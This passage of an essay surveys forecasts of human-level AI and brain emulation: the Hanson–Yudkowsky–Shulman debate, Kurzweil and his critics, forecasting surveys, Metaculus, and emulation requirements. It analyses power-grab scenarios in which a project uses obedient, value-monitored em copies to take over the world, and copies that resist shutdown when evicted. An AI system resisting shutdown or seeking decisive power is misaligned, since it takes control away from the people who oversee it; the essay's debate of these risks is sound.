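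Either newcomers overrate recent work, or most of the progress was recent and the veterans were averaging it with many slow years. In the larger survey, 67% said their subfield was speeding up. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already pointed out that researchers who give a date directly tend to expect human-level AI in thirty or forty years, which fits badly with progress of 5 or 10% in twenty years. One of her possible explanations was that Hanson's small sample happened to cover slow subfields, or researchers who were hard to impress.

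If progress accelerated so that the total doubled every five years, a field that was 5% of the way to human level in 2012 would get there in about 2034, because going from 5% to 100% takes a little over four doublings. That is more than 350 years earlier than the date at a constant pace.

AI has progressed faster since 2022 than the constant-pace reading implies. At the rate Kautz described, language would have moved from 10% of the way in 2016 to 15% in 2026. Over those years, language models went from producing a few coherent sentences to doing nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos, 27% of which human judges found true. Describing a video is now an ordinary feature of commercial AI models. Researchers noticed the change of pace too. The 2047 median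 mentioned above comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues, and is thirteen years earlier than the previous year's median.

Dollar's pessimistic answer has held up better than the ones about language, because robots still handle unfamiliar objects much worse than people do. Hanson did specify "at current rates", but he was wrong to expect those rates to continue and to treat progress in each subfield as separate. Training large neural networks on a great deal of data advanced language, vision and programming together, which he could not have foreseen from a survey of separate subfields.

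### Bets on the route

Hanson has an even-odds bet on emulation with Joshua Fox. They will settle it as soon as non-biological general intelligences of at least human level routinely control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computing power. Hanson wins if, among those intelligences, the ones closely based on emulations of human brains control more computing power than the rest. Otherwise Fox wins. The loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in a stock-market index fund on the day of the bet is worth by then. The bet is void if its terms no longer make much sense.

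They later added a test for doubtful cases, based on which end of a spectrum the winning systems are closer to. One end is an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular brain, and the other is general algorithms like those published in AI journals. A descendant of today's language models would fall near the second end, however much human writing it had been trained on, so Hanson would lose.

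Robin Hanson has a similar bet with Matthew Barnett on whether brain emulations will come before *de novo* AGI. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on Metaculus, a site that combines people's forecasts. In autumn 2024, the combined forecast of 71 people gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. If that is right, anyone who bets on emulation at even odds would lose 94% of the stake on average.

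The same site lists Hanson's public prediction that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than a billion dollars from customers before 2025. OpenAI's sales comfortably passed that figure. The forecast was about revenue rather than intelligence, but revenue is part of the case for engineered AI, and it came sooner than he predicted.

None of this seems to have made Hanson abandon the scenario. In *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023), a talk to a workshop on emulation, he suggested that the age of emulations could begin "in the next century" and that the transition would take less than a decade. "In the next century" might mean within a hundred years or after 2100. In 2026 he spoke to another meeting of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, under the same title as his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*. However, one can study how cheap emulations would affect the economy without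 expecting them to arrive before engineered AI.

### From the first em to a new economy

Hanson described how the first emulations might arrive in "Emulations Go Foom", a post in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which the two later published. He supposed that no other kind of human-level AI existed yet. A project with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but nobody could raise that much for it. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, and everyone else who wanted one would invest heavily. Hanson doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, because he couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain.

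The first em would probably cost more than it could earn. The economist James Miller, who also took part in the debate, imagined a group that spends $300 million renting spare computing capacity. It might be able to use $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours and run an em at a tenth of human speed. That em would be useless as a worker but would convince everyone that cheap ems were coming. Meanwhile the leading projects would look for shortcuts in the emulation, checking each time that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, after which further savings would be hard to find. Sales would start once an em cost less than the wages of some profession.

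Copying then changes the labour market. Hanson imagines an em contract lawyer who is neutral about whether there should be more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, and might agree even if it had to borrow the price of its own computer. Even if only a few lawyers reason this way, copying continues until legal wages fall to the lowest that any of them will accept. Most human lawyers lose their jobs, although there are more lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of the same person. The same would happen in other professions once somebody paid for one em to learn the work.

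Total wealth would rise while wages fell, so ownership would matter a great deal. A summary of a talk on Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes ems who earn only enough to subsist, organise themselves in clans of copies and think up to a thousand times faster than humans. In this scenario, humans have retired and live off very fast-growing capital, in an economy that might double every month.

At that rate output would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. But an em running a thousand times faster than a person would experience 83 years between doublings, so to the fastest ems this economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours. An "age of em" could last only a year or two by the calendar but feel as long as a civilisation's whole history to the ems living in it.

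In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson argues that the transition to ems would be gentlest if computing power were the last technology to mature, because the first ems would then be expensive and would get cheaper as computers did. If cell models came last, cheap computers would already be everywhere, and the first working em could turn into millions within weeks. He argues that civilisation would be especially vulnerable to collapse or to a "central power grab" during the transition, so he wants to speed up cell modelling the most, speed up scanning by less, and if anything delay computing power.

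### Hunting, farming, industry

Hanson bases the idea of a month-long doubling time on history as well as on the economics of copying. He divides the human past into three periods of roughly steady growth. By his rough figures, the hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every thousand, and the industrial economy about every fifteen. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry then sped it up more than 60-fold. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

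*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had also forecast fast growth, but with a different argument that used only two growth modes. In the slow mode, people's impatience limits growth, because they would rather consume some of their wealth than invest it. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half, or around 2150.

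Three periods are weak evidence because they contain only two jumps. The second jump was about a quarter the size of the first. If the next jump shrinks in the same proportion, growth would speed up only about fifteenfold, and the economy would double once a year instead of once a month. The figures for hunter-gatherers are also reconstructions, since there are no economic records from that time. The series gives no reason to expect emulation in particular, because engineered AI that could do most jobs would be just as easy to copy.

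Yudkowsky went further, objecting that Hanson had picked the wrong events. He thought farming set "too low a standard" for a list of great innovations that began with animal and human brains. In his view, a hundred times as many people did not produce a hundred times as much new thinking, and farming mattered mainly because it led to writing and specialists. In *The Weak Inside View* he complained about an opponent who kept "extending the same graph on outward". Moore's law, for example, describes chips that human engineers designed, and need not hold once the designers run on those chips.

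Hanson defends the comparison in *Foom Debate, Again*. He argues that the event Yudkowsky predicts would be a sudden, lasting rise in the growth rate of the world's overall capacity, so it makes sense to look at earlier events of that kind. This seems a good reason to consult the historical record, but not to trust it to within a factor of ten.

### Would one project pull ahead?

Hanson expects the whole economy to speed up, with no single project taking over. In 2008 he supported this view with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that used them that way. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing, years before anyone else had them. Engelbart then lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that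 good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

He also thought that the size of a leader's advantage depends on how easily others can copy it. Human ancestors left chimpanzees behind because useful genes can't cross between species. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could watch and imitate them. He expected knowledge from em projects to leak to others in the same way.

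Carl Shulman, later Bostrom's co-author on the evolutionary argument, replied in two posts. The first was about research. Let *s* be the researcher-years that people and ems have spent on improving emulations, *h* the amount of hardware a project has, and *e* the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project then gains researcher-years at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

where *e* rises as *s* does. Whatever the shape of *e*, ten times as much hardware gets the project to any given level of efficiency in a tenth of the time. Human engineers will have brought the project to the point where an em costs less than a human engineer, and there will be only some thousands of them. If there were 5,000, and the project then got hold of enough servers for ten million ems, it could do a year of the old team's work in a little over four hours.

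The formula leaves out the inefficiency of having ten million people work on one problem and the computers they would need for tests, so four hours is far too short. But the jump in effort could be real even if most of it were wasted. Shulman thought a government could hand over the nation's server farms. A private project could raise the money quietly by selling music, games and books made by its ems.

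Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. A firm that makes money from ems can spend more on research, but so can anyone else with money, and Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its researchers at cost while everyone else pays the market price. Hanson replied that a firm using its own em gives up the rent somebody else would have paid. He argued that if supplying itself gave a firm such an advantage, firms would merge into huge conglomerates, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than their parts.

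Hanson is right if em labour is for sale. If the leader keeps its ems to itself, rivals can't hire them, and the size of the lead depends on how long the leader can afford to wait before selling them. Shulman thought a profit-seeking firm would want to wait, because selling the ems would risk losing the design. AI companies have since sold access to their models early, while also using newer ones internally before release.

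Shulman also worried about control. A project could scan a few people with the right skills and loyalties, test their copies exhaustively, and restore a saved version whenever a copy's values began to drift. It would then have millions of workers who agreed with each other, and a state with such a workforce could disarm every other state. Hanson doubted that copies would stay so united ("Ever watch twins fight?") and said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He argued that ems were a cheaper way to get work done, and that firms and countries would adopt them for profit, as they do other cheap technology.

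The second post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", used Hanson's own scenario to argue against him. Suppose millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live in a data centre, all expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who knows the new one, undercut them. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so the owner is about to switch them off. They would have strong reason to resist, and many allies, since nearly every other em could expect the same treatment before long. If the ems can resist, the humans who own the capital will probably lose it. But if the owners can make whole lineages accept death without resisting, somebody could use such obedient ems to take over the world.

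This is a strong argument against Hanson's expectation that humans would retire comfortably. It is weaker against his claim that no single project would pull ahead, because the Alices could revolt and leave nobody in charge.

### Brains that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky disagreed with both of them about what to worry about. He saw an em as a person "in silicon instead of carbon", with the usual human faults and no easy way to improve itself. He thought a world of ems would be more of the same but faster, not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. He also doubted that a project could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it worked, and thought that anyone who could do that could also make the em more intelligent. Hanson answered that the early efficiency gains would come from leaving out unnecessary detail, and he thought the 2008 emulation roadmap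 implied this too.

Yudkowsky expected the explosion to come from engineered AI that rewrites its own thinking, and he argued that one system could take off alone. His example was again the split between humans and chimpanzees. In a dialogue set before human civilisation, a sceptic insists that chimpanzees, which share about 95% of their genes with humans, will keep up by trading ideas with them. They didn't, because explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than the chimpanzee's ideas are worth. Yudkowsky suggested that one small improvement in the human line had made the next more likely. An AI that found a better way to think would pull ahead similarly, since people could not install the improvement in their own heads.

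Hanson asked why other AIs couldn't install the same improvement. Yudkowsky had explained why humans would fall behind, but in this part of the debate he did not show why other AIs would too. One AI pulls away from the rest only if its improvements don't spread to them. They might not spread if the AIs had very different designs, or if the leader kept its discoveries secret and moved fast enough.

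Both sides gave some ground:

- Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's whole list of things that help one competitor dominate, including leaks and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. He added some of his own, such as how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. Hanson put many of them on the list but wasn't sure he understood that one.
- Hanson agreed that innovations in how people innovate may be larger on average than others, that ems would cause far more inequality than computers had, and that war could sometimes pay.
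- Shulman said that he did not think peace impossible, and that most leaders who got ahead would probably plan to disarm their rivals, not kill them. What he wanted was treaties with inspections.

Nobody changed their mind about the main question, and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it again in person at the trading firm Jane Street. They disagreed about whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, although Hanson's side also lost seven votes. He put little weight on the result because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

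The AI industry has so far behaved more as Hanson expected on this point, though with engineered AI instead of ems. Several leading companies have stayed close in capability, methods have leaked between them, and progress has taken vast spending and many small improvements. But no company yet has an AI that can do all its own research, the stage at which Yudkowsky and Shulman expected a lead to start growing.

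## The case that neither route is close

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which kind of machine would come first, but each thought at least one route was workable. Others think scientists don't yet know enough for either. In their view, designing a mind takes an understanding of minds that nobody has, copying a brain takes much of the same understanding, and faster computers don't supply it. Most of these sceptics would agree that machines could eventually surpass people, and doubt only the date. A smaller group doubts that general superhuman AI is a clear enough idea to forecast.

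### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known case against an early date in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (*MIT Technology Review*, October 2011), which answered Kurzweil's forecast of 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

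They doubted the first because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level of explanation becomes. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among its neurons. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", under which each advance speeds up the next, might then hold for chips but not for neuroscience.

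Allen and Greaves argued that the need to understand how the brain works would also slow attempts to copy one. In their example, described in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. A complete wiring diagram of a brain would be inadequate for the same reason. They held that building advanced software from scratch also requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (reprinted in alfin2200, 2011). The AI of their day seemed to support this, since its programs did one thing well and produced nonsense outside their speciality.

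The argument is weakest on timing. AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves describe progress only in qualitative terms, such as "slow" and "far", which aren't enough to determine whether the work will be finished by 2045. Diminishing returns to research can also coexist with steady progress, as they did in the chip industry.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied within a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read his book. His main argument against the complexity brake was that the genome limits how complex the brain's design can be, which he had already argued in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006).

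The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fill roughly 750 million bytes. Much of it repeats, and Kurzweil estimated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes. A list of the brain's hundred trillion or so connections would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, so the genome can't specify them one at a time. It must contain rules for building a few kinds of circuit many times over, and experience must supply the remaining detail. Kurzweil concluded from this that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears", a line quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*.

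In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010), a biologist replied to an earlier version of this argument. The biologist argued that a genome's size doesn't limit the complexity of what develops from it, because the genome starts a process in which cells interact and add information at every stage. Similarly, counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't measure the complexity of all the software that runs on it.

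The biologist seems right about emulation. An emulation has to reproduce an adult brain, including everything that development and learning have added, and a short genome doesn't make those additions easier to work out. Kurzweil's argument supports engineered AI better. If a short set of instructions plus experience can produce a mind, a short learning program plus data might produce one too. Language models somewhat fit this pattern, because their training programs are tiny compared with what the models learn.

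In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) makes Hanson's point against Allen that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this objection with their bird example.

### What each side expected of 2026

As of 2026, one language model can translate, write software and do advanced mathematics, although there is still no scientific theory of human cognition. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that AI would remain limited to narrow programs without such a theory. An AI researcher made a related argument in Scroll.in, that nobody had ever built a system that could recursively improve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine has since recursively improved itself in a limited way, without changing the model inside it.

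Kurzweil predicted that AI would have broad abilities by about now, but he expected them to come from reverse-engineered brain regions, and they did not. The "complexity brake", the argument that progress slows as understanding a natural system requires more specialized knowledge, has held up better for the brain itself, and many neuroscientists still doubt that emulation is near.

The brake could also apply to AI research. Engineers don't understand in detail how a large language model produces its answers. So far they have improved the models anyway, mostly by training them with more computing power and better data. If that stops working and the next advance depends on understanding how the models work internally, progress could slow for much the reason Allen and Greaves gave.

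### Is text enough?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks machines will eventually outdo people, but not through language models. He argues that a system needs a model of the physical world to predict the effects of its actions and plan them, and that text contains too little of the information this requires. By one of his estimates, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes by sight, roughly as much as the text in a very large training set, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

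He has also argued that errors accumulate because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of staying correct, and a 10,000-token answer has almost none.

The best reply to the second argument is that models can recover from errors. They now write very long chains of reasoning before they answer, notice some of their own mistakes, and generally do better on hard problems when they can write more. The first argument led LeCun to predict, in a January 2022 interview, that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year and a half, ordinary chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

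LeCun's argument is still plausible for robots, which learn physical skills much more slowly than children do. But AI research happens on computers, so language models might automate enough of it to start an intelligence explosion, or to find the kind of system he wants, even if he is right that they will never match a person in a kitchen or a workshop.

### Half the time is not good enough

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to METR's time horizons when they first appeared in 2025 because they were based on a 50% success rate, which he considered too low to count as being able to do a job. Reliability falls further when a job consists of many tasks in a row. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and never corrects itself, it finishes the whole job correctly only 36% of the time.

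METR's data allow a rough estimate of how much a stricter standard would change the dates. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but at only 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. That gap is about two and a third doublings, or nine months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR's curve implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, nearly eight doublings below the 50% figure, or two and a half years of progress at the same rate. The 99% figure is very rough because it extrapolates the curve well past the data. Still, Marcus's objection seems to justify adding a few years to the forecasts rather than decades, unless progress on the last few per cent is much slower than on the rest.

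Reliability also matters less where a computer can check the work. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and the computer can identify it. More attempts don't help much when the work is hard to check, as with a legal strategy or a choice of research topic.

Marcus has his own record of early pessimism. He published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Later that year he listed five things AI would not be able to do by 2029, and offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on them. One was to turn arbitrary written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify, which AI systems already do for many proofs. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no robot is close to doing.

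### Adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt both the predicted date of superhuman AI and the usefulness of the idea. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. They argue that a better AI method likewise has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. The stages move at different speeds, and the later ones depend on people. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

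They also think forecasters should ask how much power a system has to change the world, not how intelligent it will become. People have always increased their own power with tools, so a future AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with unaided people. On this view, a machine could exceed humans on every test and still leave them in control of most things that matter.

According to an essay from the venture firm Pebblebed, mathematics and computer science have no notion of "intelligence" precise enough to prove theorems or compute bounds on what a superintelligent system could do. The essay argues that terms such as AGI rest on intuitions about what "smart" means.

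This objection doesn't defeat Chalmers's version of the explosion argument, which doesn't depend on a measure of general intelligence. Slow adoption would also do little to slow an explosion, because one could start inside a few companies whose staff build AI, understand it and want to use it. Those companies have adopted their own agents very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger about what would follow an explosion. Even a very capable system couldn't transform medicine, law or housing until hospitals, courts and construction sites changed, unless it could do without their cooperation.

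Their view of adoption is not unusual among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in predicting world events. Narayanan was an adviser. The experts expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in 2030. That would be a large change in five years, but most work would stay much as it is.

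### The long forecasts

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI on sale to the public that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

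| Forecasters | Event | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same researchers | Every occupation becomes possible to automate | 2098 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI as defined above, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same, on the same condition | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI, by the site's definition | October 2032 |

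The dates in the third row apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that condition, the median estimates were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Combining these medians gives very roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

The definition also makes the date later, because an AI that could do all of a laboratory's research but was mediocre at tax law would not count. That explains some of the gap between 2050 and the forecasts of 2027, but not all of it, since those forecasters mostly expect AI to be good at work like tax law soon after it can do the research.

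There is direct evidence that panels like this one underestimate progress. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one version of the test, and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because this version had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three.

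The spring survey asked when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The best model had a horizon of an hour and a half when the survey opened, so doubling every four months would bring it to eight hours in early 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached three hours. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it had not started when they answered.

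The first two rows come from a later round of the AI Impacts survey, which had put the date for machines that beat people at every task at 2061 in 2016 and 2047 in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues gave usable answers. About one in ten of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. Nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap between the dates in the two rows, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should also make it possible to automate every job. A gap that size suggests that many respondents are not reporting a settled belief about when AI will arrive, and that their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

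### Metaculus moved the other way

While the surveyed researchers moved their forecasts earlier, the Metaculus forecast moved later for most of 2025. A February 2025 copy of the site's question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), shows a median of April 2030. By late October the median was June 2033. Saved copies in Longterm Wiki show April 2033 on 26 February 2026 and September 2032 on 15 March. By late July the median was October 2032, two and a half years later than in the February 2025 copy.

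A second question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, uses a definition that is easier to meet. Its median forecast was December 2026 in a copy of the page from December 2024, and August 2028 in July 2026, so the predicted date moved later by about a month for every month that passed.

Some individual forecasters followed a similar path. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. All the Metaculus readings predate METR's November report on Anthropic, which prompted many others to move theirs earlier.

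The definition may explain part of the delay. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* repeats the criteria, which include a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics can delay the date however fast language models improve. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that the definition is too easy in other ways, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs or contribute original science. The article also suggests that the site may attract forecasters who are unusually interested in AI, which would tend to make its dates too early.

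### What a bad record implies

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala published a study of AI predictions, 95 of which gave dates. More than a third put human-level AI between about 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and current predictions looked much like ones that had already failed. The median date was 2040. The Economic Realms' *Future Studies can have great relevance to economics* gives Armstrong's own 80% range as "something like five to 100 years".

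The most famous failed forecasts have come from optimists. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions, and only one of the first five to come due was right. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the ledger picks the loudest claims, it is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

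Pessimists have been wrong as well. In 1997 an astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but a computer did so nineteen years later. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. The same people overestimated progress in green technology, expecting far more carbon capture in 2024 than there was, so they were not cautious about everything.

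Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters most of all. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who expected slightly faster progress than occurred. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close to the actual results on four benchmarks and much too low on only one, a test of computer-security skills. Forecasting benchmark results a year ahead seems possible. Nobody has shown the same for human-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts of that kind to learn from.

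Forecasters who do well on short-term questions won't necessarily be the people to trust about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had already been resolved was almost unrelated to their views on the risks of the coming century.

The failed predictions show that such forecasts have large errors, and larger errors make both very early and very late dates more likely, although sceptics often take the failures as a reason to expect a late date. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 has a median of 2050 and thinks there is an even chance that the wait will be between 13 and 44 years. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the chance of arrival by 2030 is about 2%, and the chance of arrival after 2100 is about 11%. If the forecaster then looks at the record and doubles the curve's spread without moving the median, the chance of arrival by 2030 rises to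 about 16%, and the chance of arrival after 2100 rises to about 27%.

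## What emulating a human brain would take

Allen and Greaves were right that a complete diagram of a brain would not be enough to run one. An emulation also needs the strength and type of each connection, and rules for how every part responds to its neighbours and changes over time. No single instrument can supply all of this. The process that Zanichelli and colleagues describe comes down to five steps:

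1. Record the activity of neurons in a living brain.
2. Preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it up, and image it finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.
3. Trace every neuron through the images and list its connections.
4. Fit mathematical models of cells and synapses to the data.
5. Run the models together on a computer, connected to a robotic or simulated body.

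Imaging a human brain and tracing its neurons would be an enormous task, but it looks possible. Recording the activity of every neuron looks impossible, and fitting the models depends on biology that nobody yet understands.

### How much detail to copy

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom sorted possible models into eleven levels of detail. A level 1 model would represent a mind as a set of modules that process information, and a level 11 model would include quantum interactions between molecules. The table gives their estimates for some of the levels in between.

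| Level | What the model tracks | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
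| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3×10¹⁴ |

Each speed estimate is the number of things to track multiplied by the operations per update and the updates per second. Level 6 tracks 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations, each needing 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, for a total of 10²⁵ operations a second. Level 4 tracks 10¹⁵ synapses, each needing 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second. That gives 10¹⁹, so the published figure of 10¹⁸ seems to be ten times too low.

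More detailed models need more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. A model of every molecule would need little biological theory, because the basic mechanics is well known, but no foreseeable computer could run it. A level 3 model would run on a 2008 supercomputer, but researchers would first have to work out how groups of neurons behave.

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most of the experts thought that a level from 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 6.7×10¹³ FLOP/s on this kind of work. Level 4 would take about 15,000 of them at the published figure, level 5 about 150 million, and level 6 about 150 billion.

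AI Impacts found estimates by other authors as low as 10¹² and as high as 10²⁸. Some of the low ones are estimates of how much computing it takes to do what a brain does by any method. Hans Moravec, for example, started from the computing that image-processing programs need to match the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain. Such estimates are relevant to engineered AI, but they are little help in working out how much computing it would take to copy a brain's internal workings.

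Emulating a brain at any but the most detailed levels assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that the brain's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on details below some size. Computers have this property, so an emulator can copy an old computer's bits and ignore the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep changing the large ones. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation may be infeasible.

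The evidence on how much detail an emulation needs is mixed. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision about what it senses, so small causes can have large effects. But brains also work despite considerable random noise. A model whose errors were smaller than that noise would soon stop matching the original moment by moment, but it would still do the sorts of things the original might have done. This suggests that an emulation can leave out individual molecules, but it doesn't show whether level 4 is enough.

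### Recording a living brain

Recordings serve two purposes. They show how strongly and how quickly neurons respond, and they give researchers something to compare the finished model with.

An ideal recording would capture every spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron fires) from every neuron. Sampling 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second. The best optical methods can record about a million mouse neurons up to ten times a second, which is less than a millionth of that rate. These methods rely on genetic changes that make active neurons glow, and brain tissue scatters so much light that microscopes cannot distinguish single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres.

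To record individual neurons in people, researchers have to use electrodes. A fine probe inserted during brain surgery can record about 100 neurons at once, usually for ten to twenty minutes. Enough probes to cover the whole brain would wreck it. Functional MRI covers the whole brain without surgery, but each point in a typical high-resolution image averages tens of thousands of neurons. The signal is also so slow that more than twenty spoken words can affect a single image.

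Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete single-neuron recordings of a human brain will never be possible. Most of the model's information about how neurons behave would therefore have to come from dead tissue. They propose recording neural activity in small animals, mapping the same animals' brains, learning how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, and then applying the results to larger brains. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), calls this approach speculative, although he led the project behind their report. A rule that works in fish may not apply to human neurons, and this would be hard to check without complete human recordings.

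### Slicing and imaging

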